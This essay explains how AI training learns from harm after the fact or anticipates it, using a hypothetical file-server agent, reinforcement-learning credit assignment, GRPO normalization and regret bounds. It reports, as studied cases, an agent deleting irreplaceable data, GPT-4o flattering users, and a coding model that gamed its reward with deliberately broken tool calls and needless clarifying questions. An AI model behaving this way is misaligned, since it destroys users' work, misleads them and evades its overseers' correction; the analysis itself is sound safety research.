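# Learning from harm after the fact and anticipating it beforehand in AI alignment

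## What is the difference between learning from harm and anticipating it?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One way to make a system safer is to let it act, wait for something to go wrong, and then train it not to do that again. Another is to predict what an action would lead to before the system takes it, and choose a different action if the outcome would be bad. Learning from harm requires that some harm has already happened and can be traced to the decision that caused it, while anticipating harm requires a forecast good enough to act on. Many methods in use combine elements of both, so it helps to ask where and when each method gets its information about harm.

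Suppose an accounting firm gives an AI agent access to its file server and tells it to free some disk space. An agent is a system that chooses actions and receives observations, here a language model that can run commands. The agent lists the folders by size, finds a large one that nobody has opened for a year, and deletes it. Three weeks later, someone looks for a client's records and finds that the folder held the only copy. This example is hypothetical, but Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reported a similar case in which a developer wanted to clear digital junk from a computer and the AI assistant deleted 700 gigabytes.

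### The disk agent in the terms of reinforcement learning

The rule by which an agent chooses its actions is its policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard definition: a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. For the disk agent, the state is roughly what it has seen so far (the instruction, the list of folders, the space left), and the actions are the commands it could run next. A reward is a number that scores an action in a state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of

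r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Lambert's example is a thermostat that begins by switching the heater on and off at random. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and over many attempts it settles into heating the room when the room is cold. Nobody has to write that rule down.

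If the disk agent gets a reward of 1 for freeing space and −100 for destroying records that someone needs, it can arrive at a sensible policy in two broad ways. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) defines a model-free method as one that learns a controller without learning a model, and a model-based method as one that learns a model and derives the controller from it. The model here is a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action in a given state.

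A model-free disk agent in effect keeps a running score for "delete a large folder that nobody opens". The score rises after each deletion that causes no trouble and falls after each loss. A model-based agent estimates the chance p that the folder holds the only copy of something, and computes the expected reward of deleting it as 1 − 100p. Leaving the folder alone earns 0, so deletion is worth it only when p is below one in a hundred. With enough experience both agents may end up with much the same policy, but the model-free one learns it by losing records. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that model-free methods may need many interactions with the environment to find a good policy, which is a problem when real interactions are expensive.

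All of this assumes that the −100 reaches the agent at all. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human judgement takes the place of a reward from the environment. Lambert divides it into three steps:

1. Train a language model that can follow instructions.
2. Collect people's preferences between its responses, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences.
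3. Adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model.

In the standard version, an episode is one prompt and one response. The reward covers the response as a whole, usually with no discounting, and the response has no effect on what the model sees next. This simplification is reasonable for a question about history, but for the disk agent it leaves out the three weeks that matter. Developers can treat a longer exchange as a single episode, as Lambert notes, but it still has to end at some point.

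Replacing the human judgement with an automatic check does not fix this. Outcome-based training bases the reward on the result, and a developer could easily write a program that measures free disk space after the agent finishes and therefore counts the deletion as a success.

### Four places where information about harm can enter

| Where the information enters | In the disk example | Source of the forecast | Real damage first? |
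|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training after real harm | The firm reports the lost records, and developers train the agent against such deletions | None needed | Yes |
| Penalty in training after simulated harm | A simulated firm finds its records missing, and the agent receives the penalty there | The simulator | No |
| Rater's forecast during training | A person reads the deletion command and gives it a low rating because it looks risky | The rater | No |
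| Prediction at the moment of action | Before the command runs, a world model predicts that the only copy may disappear, and the agent moves the folder instead | The agent or a separate checker | No |

A post-hoc penalty is a negative training signal that follows realized harm, meaning harm that actually happened. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, describe a common industrial version of this process: a deployed system makes an error, someone logs it, and engineers gather similar data and retrain. The advantage is that nobody has to imagine the failure in advance. Apart from the damage itself, Chang and colleagues worry that the repair can be too narrow. They cite a self-driving system involved in a fatal crash with a parked firetruck in 2023. They infer that the developer patched that scenario, because no more firetruck crashes came to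 light, but in 2025 the same system was in a crash involving a parked school bus. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes harm reduction in AI generally as a "whack-a-mole approach" that sometimes addresses a problem only after it has hurt someone.

Prediction at the moment of action comes entirely before the harm in question, though the world model may well have learned from harm that others have already suffered. A language model that predicts trouble from deleting an unfamiliar folder, for example, has probably read about other people's lost files. The attraction of prediction is that the firm's own records can survive.

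The other two entry points mix learning from harm with anticipating it. With simulated harm, the agent learns from a penalty just as it would from a real one, but the event behind the penalty is a prediction. In Dyna, a training scheme that Murphy describes, the agent takes a real step, updates its estimate of how good that action was, and records the result in its world model. It then draws a batch of imagined steps from the model and applies the same update to those, so it learns from imagined lost records the same way it learns from real ones. Murphy calls this background planning, as opposed to decision-time planning, where the agent searches forward from its current state each time it has to choose.

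For language models, the simulator is often another language model. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model generate events that could follow from a piece of advice, then events that could follow from those, each with a rough likelihood and severity. The model also describes how particular groups of people would fare. Sun and colleagues use this feedback in two ways. They can have the advising model revise its answer on the spot, which puts the forecast at the moment of action but requires a simulation for every answer. Or they can retrain it to prefer revised answers over less safe ones, after which it answers without running the simulation. Retraining uses simulations only in advance, so it relies on the lesson carrying over to new cases.

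A rater's forecast is also a mixed case, because the rater is judging something the agent has already done but whose consequences are still to come. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that ordinary RLHF mostly works this way. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of the conversation has not yet used the product, so the rating depends on a guess about how the purchase will turn out. A rating given before the consequences are known is called foresight feedback, and it is weak because the agent's own words can shape the guess. If the disk agent reports that it has "removed obsolete data", a rater who sees little else will probably approve. To address this, Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome and show it to the rater first, which turns the rating into hindsight feedback and moves the method into the simulated-harm row of the table.

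### Delay, rarity and irreversibility

The lost records are a hard case for three separate reasons. The harm came to light late. It was rare, since most folders that nobody has opened for a year contain nothing anyone will miss. And it was irreversible. A nightly backup would have made the records recoverable, but the harm would still have been rare and come to light late.

When harm appears long after the decision that caused it, the agent has made many other decisions in the meantime, so it is hard to apply a post-hoc penalty to the right one. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore considered this problem, called credit assignment, the biggest one facing a reinforcement learning agent. Anticipating harm avoids the need to trace it back to a decision, but harm that comes three weeks later has to be forecast three weeks ahead. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao,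 Liu and colleagues (2026) found that language models predicted safety risks substantially worse over longer horizons.

A post-hoc penalty has too few examples to work from when harms are rare. Chang and colleagues use a simplified model in which a deployed system has a fixed number of equally likely failure scenarios and encounters one per round. If there are 100 scenarios and 99 are already fixed, the last takes another 100 rounds on average to appear. Anticipating the harm doesn't require waiting for that failure, but the prediction must hold in a situation that may be new to the world model.

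No later action can repair the damage from an irreversible error, so a post-hoc penalty can improve only the next decision. Preventing the damage requires anticipating it correctly the first time. People use the word "irreversible" loosely, however. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's system-wide version of Python to get one project running, which breaks other services that depend on the old version. The paper calls this damage irreversible but notes that reinstalling the system would undo it. Reinstalling takes time and effort, but it does fix the problem, whereas a folder that no longer exists anywhere can't be recovered.

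Anticipating harm also requires a judgement about which outcomes are bad, in addition to an accurate prediction. A world model could correctly predict that running the command will delete the folder and free 40 gigabytes of disk space, as the firm asked. The judgement that losing the only copy of a client's records is bad has to come from elsewhere. In the expected reward 1 − 100p, p comes from the forecast, but somebody has to choose the 100. Chen and colleagues' system also separates the two, checking predicted outcomes against a written set of safety policies because, as they put it, "State prediction is not equivalent to risk prediction." If the policies leave out a kind of harm, this check won't catch it, even when the forecast is accurate.

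### Two meanings of "reactive"

Much of this literature contrasts "reactive" safety with something better, but authors define "reactive" differently. Chang and colleagues use it for a process in which developers learn after harm, patching the system once it has failed in use.

Chen and colleagues use "reactive" differently, for a guardrail that reviews each action before it runs but looks only at the current state and the proposed action, without forecasting later effects. *DreamGuard* (2026) also uses the term for guardrails that miss risks emerging over many steps. In the disk agent's case, such a filter might check that the folder is not part of the operating system and that the agent has permission to delete it, and then allow the command. The filter acts before the harm, so in timing it belongs with anticipation. But it relies on earlier rules or training data, and if nobody thought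 of folders with no second copy, it has no basis for blocking the deletion.

Sun and colleagues use "reactive feedback" in another sense, to mean a rater's immediate, intuitive judgement of a response. In the table above, that judgement counts as a forecast.

The label "proactive" can also mislead. In Chang and colleagues' formal model, the proactive process they recommend still begins with a logged error. It differs from a reactive process because developers then try to fix the whole family of situations that share the error's cause. After the loss of the client's records, they would train the agent to look for a second copy before deleting anything, whereas a narrower patch would only protect folders that look like that client's. The broader training benefits later clients, but it happens after the first client has lost the records.

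## How does a late penalty reach the decision that caused the harm?

To retrain the disk agent after the firm's loss, developers have a penalty of −100 and a log of everything the agent did. Training has to use that single number to lower the probability of particular commands in particular situations. But delay can shrink the penalty, common training methods also penalize commands that did no damage, and one popular method discards the penalty's size.

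### From a penalty to a lower probability

Take a single decision. The agent has found the large folder and will either delete it or leave it, and at present it deletes such folders 20% of the time. That probability depends on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. One parameter is enough for this example: a score θ, where the probability of deletion is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After each attempt, a policy-gradient method changes θ by

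learning rate × reward × slope

where the slope is the rate at which the log-probability of the chosen action rises with θ. For a deletion, the slope is one minus the probability of deleting, or 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a reward of −100, θ falls by 0.8, and the probability of deletion drops from 20% to about 10%. A reward of +1 would have raised it to only 20.1%.

A real run contains many commands. The probability of the whole run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's commands and of the server's responses to them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the server's terms then drop out of the slope, because the agent's parameters have no effect on how the server works. The slope of the expected reward is therefore the average, over many runs, of

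R × (∇ log π(a₁|s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂|s₂) + …)

Here R is the total reward of the run, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ is the slope with respect to all the parameters. This method is REINFORCE. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes it as the simplest policy-gradient method. Because R multiplies every term in the sum, a penalty makes the folder listing, the deletion and the closing report all less likely.

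In principle, averaging over many runs separates the harmful action from the harmless ones. Agents also list folders in runs that end well, so the updates for listing folders tend to cancel, while deletion keeps appearing in runs that end badly. Developers speed this up by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward over recent runs, from each run's reward, and they call the difference the advantage. A baseline that does not depend on the action reduces the noise and leaves the average update unchanged (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). Long runs are still noisy, however. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a single success-or-failure reward at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than for a single turn.

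### What discounting does to the penalty

The formula above gives every action the full reward. A discounted version gives each action only the rewards that come after it, multiplied by γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 500 steps later is multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. The 100-point penalty for losing the records then counts as about 0.66 points against the deletion.

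The agent also earned 1 point immediately for freeing the space. Its total for the deletion is about 1 − 0.66 = 0.34, so it would learn to delete the folder even if the loss were certain. At this discount factor, that happens whenever the penalty comes 459 or more steps after the deletion. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the same penalty count for about 61 points, which is enough to deter the deletion. But it also counts more of the unrelated rewards from the 500 steps between the deletion and the penalty toward the deletion's total.

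In language-model training, a step is often a single token, one of the word fragments the model produces in sequence. Zhang gives an average of about 23,000 tokens for one reasoning model's answers to hard competition mathematics, and 100,000 to 500,000 or more for agents that work over many turns. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a 23,000-token answer would be divided by about 10¹⁰⁰ when applied to the first token. Developers therefore often set γ to 1, so that the final result counts equally for every token. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes this arrangement for training on outcomes.

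This lets the penalty reach early decisions, but it penalizes later ones equally. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct calls after it.

### Harm after the episode has ended

Setting γ to 1 helps only if the harm occurs before the episode ends. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open language model with 106 billion parameters, including as a coding agent. An episode ends when the model gives a final response without calling a tool, runs out of budget or hits an error. For coding tasks, the software then runs tests in the agent's sandbox (an isolated virtual machine), computes the reward and destroys the sandbox.

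A disk agent trained this way could delete the only copy of a client's records in every episode without penalty, because no client would look for them before the episode ended. The later loss is not a term in the sum of discounted rewards, so no choice of γ can make it count.

Developers could train the model on simulated or forecast harm. If they wait for a firm to report actual harm, the model has usually changed by the time they retrain it, and the update may concern commands it would now rarely choose. Some training methods deliberately leave out distant results. MONA, for example, removes long-horizon credit so that an agent has less reason to learn multi-step ways of gaming its reward.

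### How the size of the harm disappears

Even a penalty that arrives in time may lose its size. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is one of the most widely used methods for training language models to reason and to act as agents. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives the advantage

(reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

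Suppose the disk agent attempts its task eight times. One run loses records and receives a penalty of −P, and the other seven receive 0. The mean is −P/8, so the penalized run is 7P/8 below the mean and each of the others is P/8 above it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, √7 × P/8, cancels P and gives the penalized run an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, and each of the others an advantage of about +0.38.

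| Penalty for one run in eight | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage if training subtracts only the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | −0.875 |
| 100 | −2.65 | −87.5 |
| 10,000 | −2.65 | −8,750 |

Some implementations divide by seven instead of eight when they compute the variance, which makes the penalized run's advantage −2.47, whatever the size of P. If the other seven runs differ in reward among themselves, the size of the penalty relative to those differences does affect the result, but the penalized run's advantage can never fall below −2.65. If all eight runs lose the records and receive the same penalty, every advantage is zero, an example of Bay and Yearick's point that a group with identical rewards provides no learning signal.

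This can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose 2% of deletions destroy the only copy of something. With the same rewards as before, deletion is worth 1 − 100 × 0.02 = −1 on average, so the agent should leave such folders alone. If an agent that deletes half the time trains with groups of eight runs, about 92% of the groups contain no loss. In those groups, deletion scores 1 and leaving the folder scores 0, so GRPO pushes the agent towards deletion at full strength. In the other 8%, the run with the loss gets about −2.65, which is far too little to offset the other groups. On average, the update makes deletion more likely, even with a penalty of a million. Subtracting only the mean would push the agent away from deletion on average, although the agent still couldn't learn this until a training run sampled a loss.

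*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) reports the same cancellation in training a model that answers questions about images. The reward for a response to a harmful request was 1 − p, where p is a separate model's estimate of the probability that the response gave real help with the request. Han then added a penalty of λp, with λ rising as long as the average p exceeded a budget of 10%. This made the reward 1 − (1 + λ)p, but dividing by the group's standard deviation cancelled the factor 1 + λ. Although λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 during training, the model gave harmful help on 10.2% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% when trained without a budget.

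To fix this, Han standardized the ordinary reward and the harm penalty separately, then multiplied the penalty by λ. This reduced harmful help to 7.6%, and correcting systematic errors in the estimates of p reduced it to 4.8%. Separate standardization preserves the overall weight that developers give to harm, but a group with one catastrophic run still gets the same standardized penalties as a group with one slightly careless run.

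The simplest alternative is to drop the division, as the Dr. GRPO variant does. Chang, Cheng and colleagues did this when training their model to search the web, because the automatic judge grading its answers gave noisy grades. With the division, a difference of 0.1 in the grade counted as much as a difference of 1. In a paired comparison on held-out questions, the version without the division scored between 55.8 and 64.8 during training, while the version with it scored between 49.7 and 58.7.

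Dropping the division can make training worse when rewards have several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Standard GRPO produced correctly formatted output 76% of the time. Without the division the figure was 0%, and normalizing each reward separately gave 81%. Developers also usually cap the size of each update to keep training stable, so an advantage of −8,750 won't move the model 10,000 times as far in one step as an advantage of −0.875.

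### Finding the step that deserves the blame

Even if the penalty keeps its full size, it still has to reach the command that caused the harm. *RUDDER*, by Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), uses a second model to predict the run's total reward at each step. The reward for a step is then the change in that prediction.

Suppose the prediction for the disk agent's run is 0 after it lists the folders, −70 after it deletes the large one, still −70 after it writes its report, and −100 once a client asks for the records. Each step receives the change in the prediction, so the four steps receive 0, −70, 0 and −30. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that moving rewards within a run in this way leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the total stays the same.

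RUDDER assumes completed episodes, no discounting and a good predictor. If the predictor hasn't learned to link deletions with later losses, its prediction stays at 0 until the client asks, and RUDDER assigns the whole penalty to that moment. So although RUDDER learns only from harm that has already happened, it works well only once its predictor can anticipate the harm at the time of the deletion.

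In one test, an agent on a grid could collect small rewards by running away from a bomb. If it went to the bomb first, it had a 50% chance of earning 1,000 points for defusing it, but it received the points only at the end. RUDDER learned the better policy faster than every other method in the comparison. Its lead over ordinary temporal-difference learning, which passes value estimates back from later steps to earlier ones, grew exponentially with the delay. On 52 Atari games, RUDDER finished with higher average scores than the baseline on 29 and lower scores on 23, and it helped most where rewards came late. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the method works poorly on very long sequences and can create spurious rewards.

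*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan et al., 2019) proposes a method that works backwards from the outcome. It compares how likely the agent was to take an action in a given state with how likely it is to have taken that action given what happened later. Suppose the disk agent deletes large unopened folders in 20% of all runs, but did so in 90% of the runs that ended with missing records. The ratio is 4.5, so deletion gets a large share of the blame. If the agent checked the free space equally often in both sets of runs, the ratio for that action is 1 and the check gets no special blame. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is also how many times more likely the loss is after a deletion than on average. Estimating it requires enough losses to compare, which is a serious drawback when the losses are real.

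*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models without training a separate estimator. After a run, the method puts a successful outcome into the prompt and has the same model recompute the probability of each action it took. Actions whose recomputed probability is above the run's average receive extra credit on top of the usual GRPO advantage. The method assumes the model can already predict roughly which actions lead to which results.

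Tan and colleagues tested the method with a model of 7 billion parameters. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the success rate rose from 77.6% with GRPO to 91.4%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it rose from 66.1% to 73.8%.

An action may look likely in hindsight just because the model nearly always takes it. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) therefore scores each action with and without the outcome in the prompt, and compares it with other actions from matching states. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 96.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 79.4% of WebShop tasks, 9 and 11 percentage points above the published results for Tan and colleagues' method at that size.

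These gains are large, but they are in task completion, and two details of the methods matter for harm. Both methods use a mask called "do-no-harm", which removes negative step-level corrections from successful runs. If an automatic check counts the disk agent's run as a success because it freed the space, the mask removes any negative correction for the deletion. Both methods also multiply the hindsight weight by the final reward, so a failed run with a reward of 0 has a weighted return of 0 at every step, and the hindsight scores can't identify the mistake. An explicit negative reward for harm would avoid this in RELACE, which uses the actual outcome of failed runs as well as successful ones.

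Developers can also reward each step directly. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution or a run, which Zhang argues is a form of credit assignment. To train such a model, developers can pay people to label steps, or sample several continuations from each step and count how many succeed. Sampling continuations requires resetting the environment to an earlier state, which is easy for a mathematics problem but impossible when a folder has been permanently deleted.

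A step's value is usually the sum of the rewards from that step on, so many good steps can hide a bad one. Zhang describes an alternative called PURE, which uses the lowest of those rewards instead. The minimum seems the better summary for an agent that does fifty useful things and then destroys the records.

For all these methods, it would help to know how well anyone can identify the step where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of language-model agents, to test this. In *FALAT*, Rafi and Kim (2026) trace how later steps depend on earlier ones, then assess whether correcting a suspect step would have rescued the run. Their best configurations beat the competing methods in their comparison, finding the decisive step in 46.0% of the failures that other researchers had generated algorithmically and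 29.1% of the harder, hand-crafted ones. Still, a penalty that relied on such a diagnosis would land on the wrong step more often than not. Human labels may not solve this problem either, because they are expensive and often ambiguous (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026).

### Blame depends on what would have happened otherwise

Rafi and Kim's final check is about a run that never took place, the one in which the agent got the suspect step right. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by the same kind of comparison. Let U measure how well off the affected person is. The harm that an action caused is the expected value of

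max(0, U if the agent had taken the default action − U as things turned out)

given the action, the circumstances and the outcome. The default action might be doing nothing, or following standard practice. Cases where the default would have turned out worse count separately, as benefits, which is why the formula never goes below zero.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, so an agent penalized for each death has no reason to prefer one over the other. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, so its expected harm is 0. Half of those killed by treatment 2 would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

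Penalizing bad outcomes whatever their cause can also make an agent cautious in the wrong way. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant penalized for variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the assistant shrinks or cancels the investment, because market losses are treated as if it had caused them. An assistant penalized for *causing* losses has no such reason to cut Alice's expected return. A disk agent penalized whenever records go missing might likewise learn to avoid servers that are already failing, where a careful cleanup could do the most good.

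A larger penalty for deaths after treatment 2 fixes the medical example only while the drugs stay the same. Suppose treatment 1 becomes the one that kills 20% of patients, and treatment 2 becomes harmless. Both treatments still have an 80% recovery rate, so retraining on new outcomes doesn't help, and the extra penalty now steers the agent towards treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues proved a general version of this. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as the ordinary rewards of reinforcement learning do. Under mild conditions, for any factual objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes that makes the objective favor a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another would be at least as good for the user on average and cause less expected harm. The result holds even if the agent retrains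 fully after the change. The proof does not establish how likely such a change is, and a factual penalty may work well for years in a stable setting. Subtracting counterfactual harm from the objective avoids the problem under any such change, but only if the agent has the correct causal model of its new situation.

Richens and colleagues used a model that other researchers had fitted to clinical trial data to predict how patients respond to the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They measured harm relative to giving no drug. In the model, lowering the dose from the one with the greatest average benefit could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit.

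Even a post-hoc penalty needs a model of what would otherwise have happened. When an agent deletes a folder, that model is easy to overlook because it only assumes that files usually stay where they are if left alone. The model is harder to build when an agent gives advice and the client might have done the same thing without it, or when several people and programs had access to the same server.

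Logs may not be enough to settle such cases. Zhang gives an example in which a hidden coin toss decides which of two actions an agent takes, and every run succeeds. One of the actions may have been essential in the half of the runs where the agent took it, and would have been harmless in the rest. Or it may have been useless where the agent took it, and would have been ruinous in the rest. The logs look identical in both cases, although the action's average effect is positive in the first and negative in the second. The reliable way to find out is to restore the situation as it was just before the decision and try each action. Developers can do that with a snapshot of a sandbox, but the firm had no snapshot of its server from which to recover the records or rerun the decision.

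Someone also has to choose the default. Suppose the disk agent moves the folder to an old drive without making a second copy, and the drive fails a week later. If the default is to leave the folder alone, the agent caused the loss. If the default is what the firm's previous administrator would have done, which was to use the same old drive, the agent did no harm and the penalty should be zero.

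## When is it enough to correct errors after they happen?

Tracing blame matters much less when errors do little harm. Suppose the firm's server keeps deleted files for thirty days, the staff notice a missing folder the same afternoon, and developers retrain the disk agent every night. Somebody then loses about twenty minutes to a wrong deletion. Nobody needs to predict which folders matter, because staff will complain when an important one disappears. If the firm reorganizes its files, the agent makes several new mistakes, trains on them and stops making them.

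OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. OpenAI reports that improving on the tests drawn from real incidents led to safer behavior in actual use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues more generally that developers learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one. That works if the two systems are similar enough and the current one's errors are survivable.

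### Christiano's low-stakes setting

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines the second condition precisely. A setting is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little and developers can retrain the system faster than damage accumulates. This excludes, for example, settings where an AI system could seize resources or corrupt its own training before anyone corrected it. Christiano argues that in a low-stakes setting, the main remaining difficulty is finding a good training objective. New situations may cause errors until the system adapts, but by assumption those errors do little harm.

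Christiano's target is a total loss, compared with an aligned model making the same decisions, of order

ρk√T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. "Of order" means up to a constant factor, which the examples here ignore. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound is 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The total keeps growing, but the average shrinks towards zero.

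The √T comes from online learning, the study of learners that make a sequence of decisions and see the loss after each one. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, defines regret as the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed decision in hindsight. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so on average the learner eventually does as well as that fixed decision.

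Online gradient descent achieves this by taking a small step against the slope of the loss after each decision. If the steps have size η, the best setting is at most a distance D away and no slope is steeper than G, then the regret is at most

D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The left-hand term accounts for regret from starting in the wrong place, which grows as the steps get smaller. The right-hand term accounts for regret from overreacting to individual losses, which grows as the steps get larger. Choosing η = D/(G√T) balances the two terms and gives a regret of at most DG√T.

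To apply this to decisions with lasting effects, Christiano evaluates each decision by everything it leads to, assuming an aligned model makes all later decisions. The decision's loss is how much worse its results are than those of the aligned model's choice. These losses add up to the total loss, so an online learner that keeps their sum small also keeps the total small. When the disk agent destroys the only copy of some records, the loss is assigned to the deletion itself, even if the client doesn't ask for the records until three weeks later. This removes the credit assignment problem, but only by assuming that somebody can work out the loss for each decision.

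### What delay costs

Christiano's k multiplies the whole bound, but online learners can sometimes do better. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a simple method for a fixed delay, in which k copies of the learner take turns. Each copy receives the result of its last decision before its next turn, so it learns as if there were no delay. Each makes T/k decisions and has regret of about √(T/k), so the total regret is about √(kT), which in the example above is 316 instead of 1,000.

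This holds even if the losses change in the worst possible way. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) explains that if the losses follow a stable random pattern, delay only adds a term that depends on the number of outstanding results and does not grow with T.

A delay of a few days can span millions of decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 25 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. If a service gives a million answers a day, a three-day delay makes k three million. The bound ρk√T would then stay above the worst possible loss, ρT, for about 25,000 years. The tighter √(kT) version falls below the worst case after three days, and after a year it allows a loss of about 0.09ρ per answer.

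### When the bound is useless

Treating delay better does not help if ρ is too large. Suppose everything the accounting firm owns is worth 100,000 on the same scale. With ρ = 1, a total loss of 1,000 is 1% of the firm. If a single command can destroy a tenth of the firm, ρ is 10,000 and ρk is 100,000, so ten bad commands could destroy the firm before the first retraining. The bound for 10,000 decisions is then 10 million, a hundred times what the firm has to lose. The bound is still correct, but it does not exclude any loss the firm could suffer.

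Hazan writes that losses in online learning must have a limit, or a learner might never recover from its first step.

Ordinary regret can also stay low after a disaster. Suppose the agent wrecks the server on the first day, and every later action brings a loss of 1. No fixed decision would have done better on those later days, so the measured regret stays near zero. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) therefore defined policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had acted differently from the start. They proved that a learner that sees only the results of its own actions can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the environment's memory is limited, but not if the environment can react to actions from arbitrarily long ago.

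Christiano's scoring does count the loss of the server against the command that wrecked it, but this makes ρ as large as the server's value, so the setting is no longer low-stakes.

### What the argument assumes

The argument for the bound starts from a perfect objective that gives the exact loss from every decision. Christiano accepts that nobody has such an objective, partly because some consequences take years to appear. He settles for a model that does as well in expectation as the aligned model, given what people know at the time.

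The √T result for gradient descent also assumes that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that following the slope downhill leads to the lowest point. Neural network losses aren't convex, but *Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) shows that regret of order √T is still possible without convexity. Before each decision, the learner adds random noise to the sum of past losses and picks the setting that minimizes the result. It needs the noise because, as the paper also shows, no deterministic learner can make its average regret approach zero on such losses.

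This guarantee is less reassuring for a large language model. The method needs a subroutine that finds a nearly optimal setting each time, and the bound on average regret includes a factor of d^(3/2), where d is the number of parameters. With a billion parameters, the bound falls below the worst case only after roughly 10²⁷ decisions.

Christiano instead relies on the heuristic that if gradient descent fails to find the best settings, this should hurt the aligned model about as much as the actual one. The fair comparison is then with the best model that training can find. This seems reasonable for comparing two neural networks. But the firm might otherwise have given the job to an employee, and a model that does as well as the best learnable one may still be less careful than that employee.

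Low-stakes settings can still be harmful. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still cause a disaster there if people couldn't understand the pieces. In terms of the bound, the objective would be slightly wrong on each decision. If it misses 0.05 of harm per decision, the missed harm adds up to 500 over 10,000 decisions and 50,000 over a million. The bound at a million decisions is only 10,000, and retraining on the same objective won't reduce the missed harm.

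*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a commercial example of correcting errors after they happen. The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and Cursor can release a retrained version every five hours, after checking it on a set of tests. In a comparison run with users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

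The problems Cursor reports came from the objective, much as Christiano's argument would suggest. Cursor had been discarding examples with incorrect tool calls, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call whenever it expected to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

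Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved than in a simulation. That is plausible for faults that users notice, but an edit with a security hole that nobody finds for six months would still count among the edits that stayed in the code.

### A limit on harm instead of a price

Even when errors do little harm, somebody has to decide how much harm to accept for a given benefit. In the disk example, that meant choosing the penalty of −100. In constrained reinforcement learning, developers instead set a limit on harm, and the training process determines the size of the penalty. Each action has a reward and a separate cost, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most a limit d.

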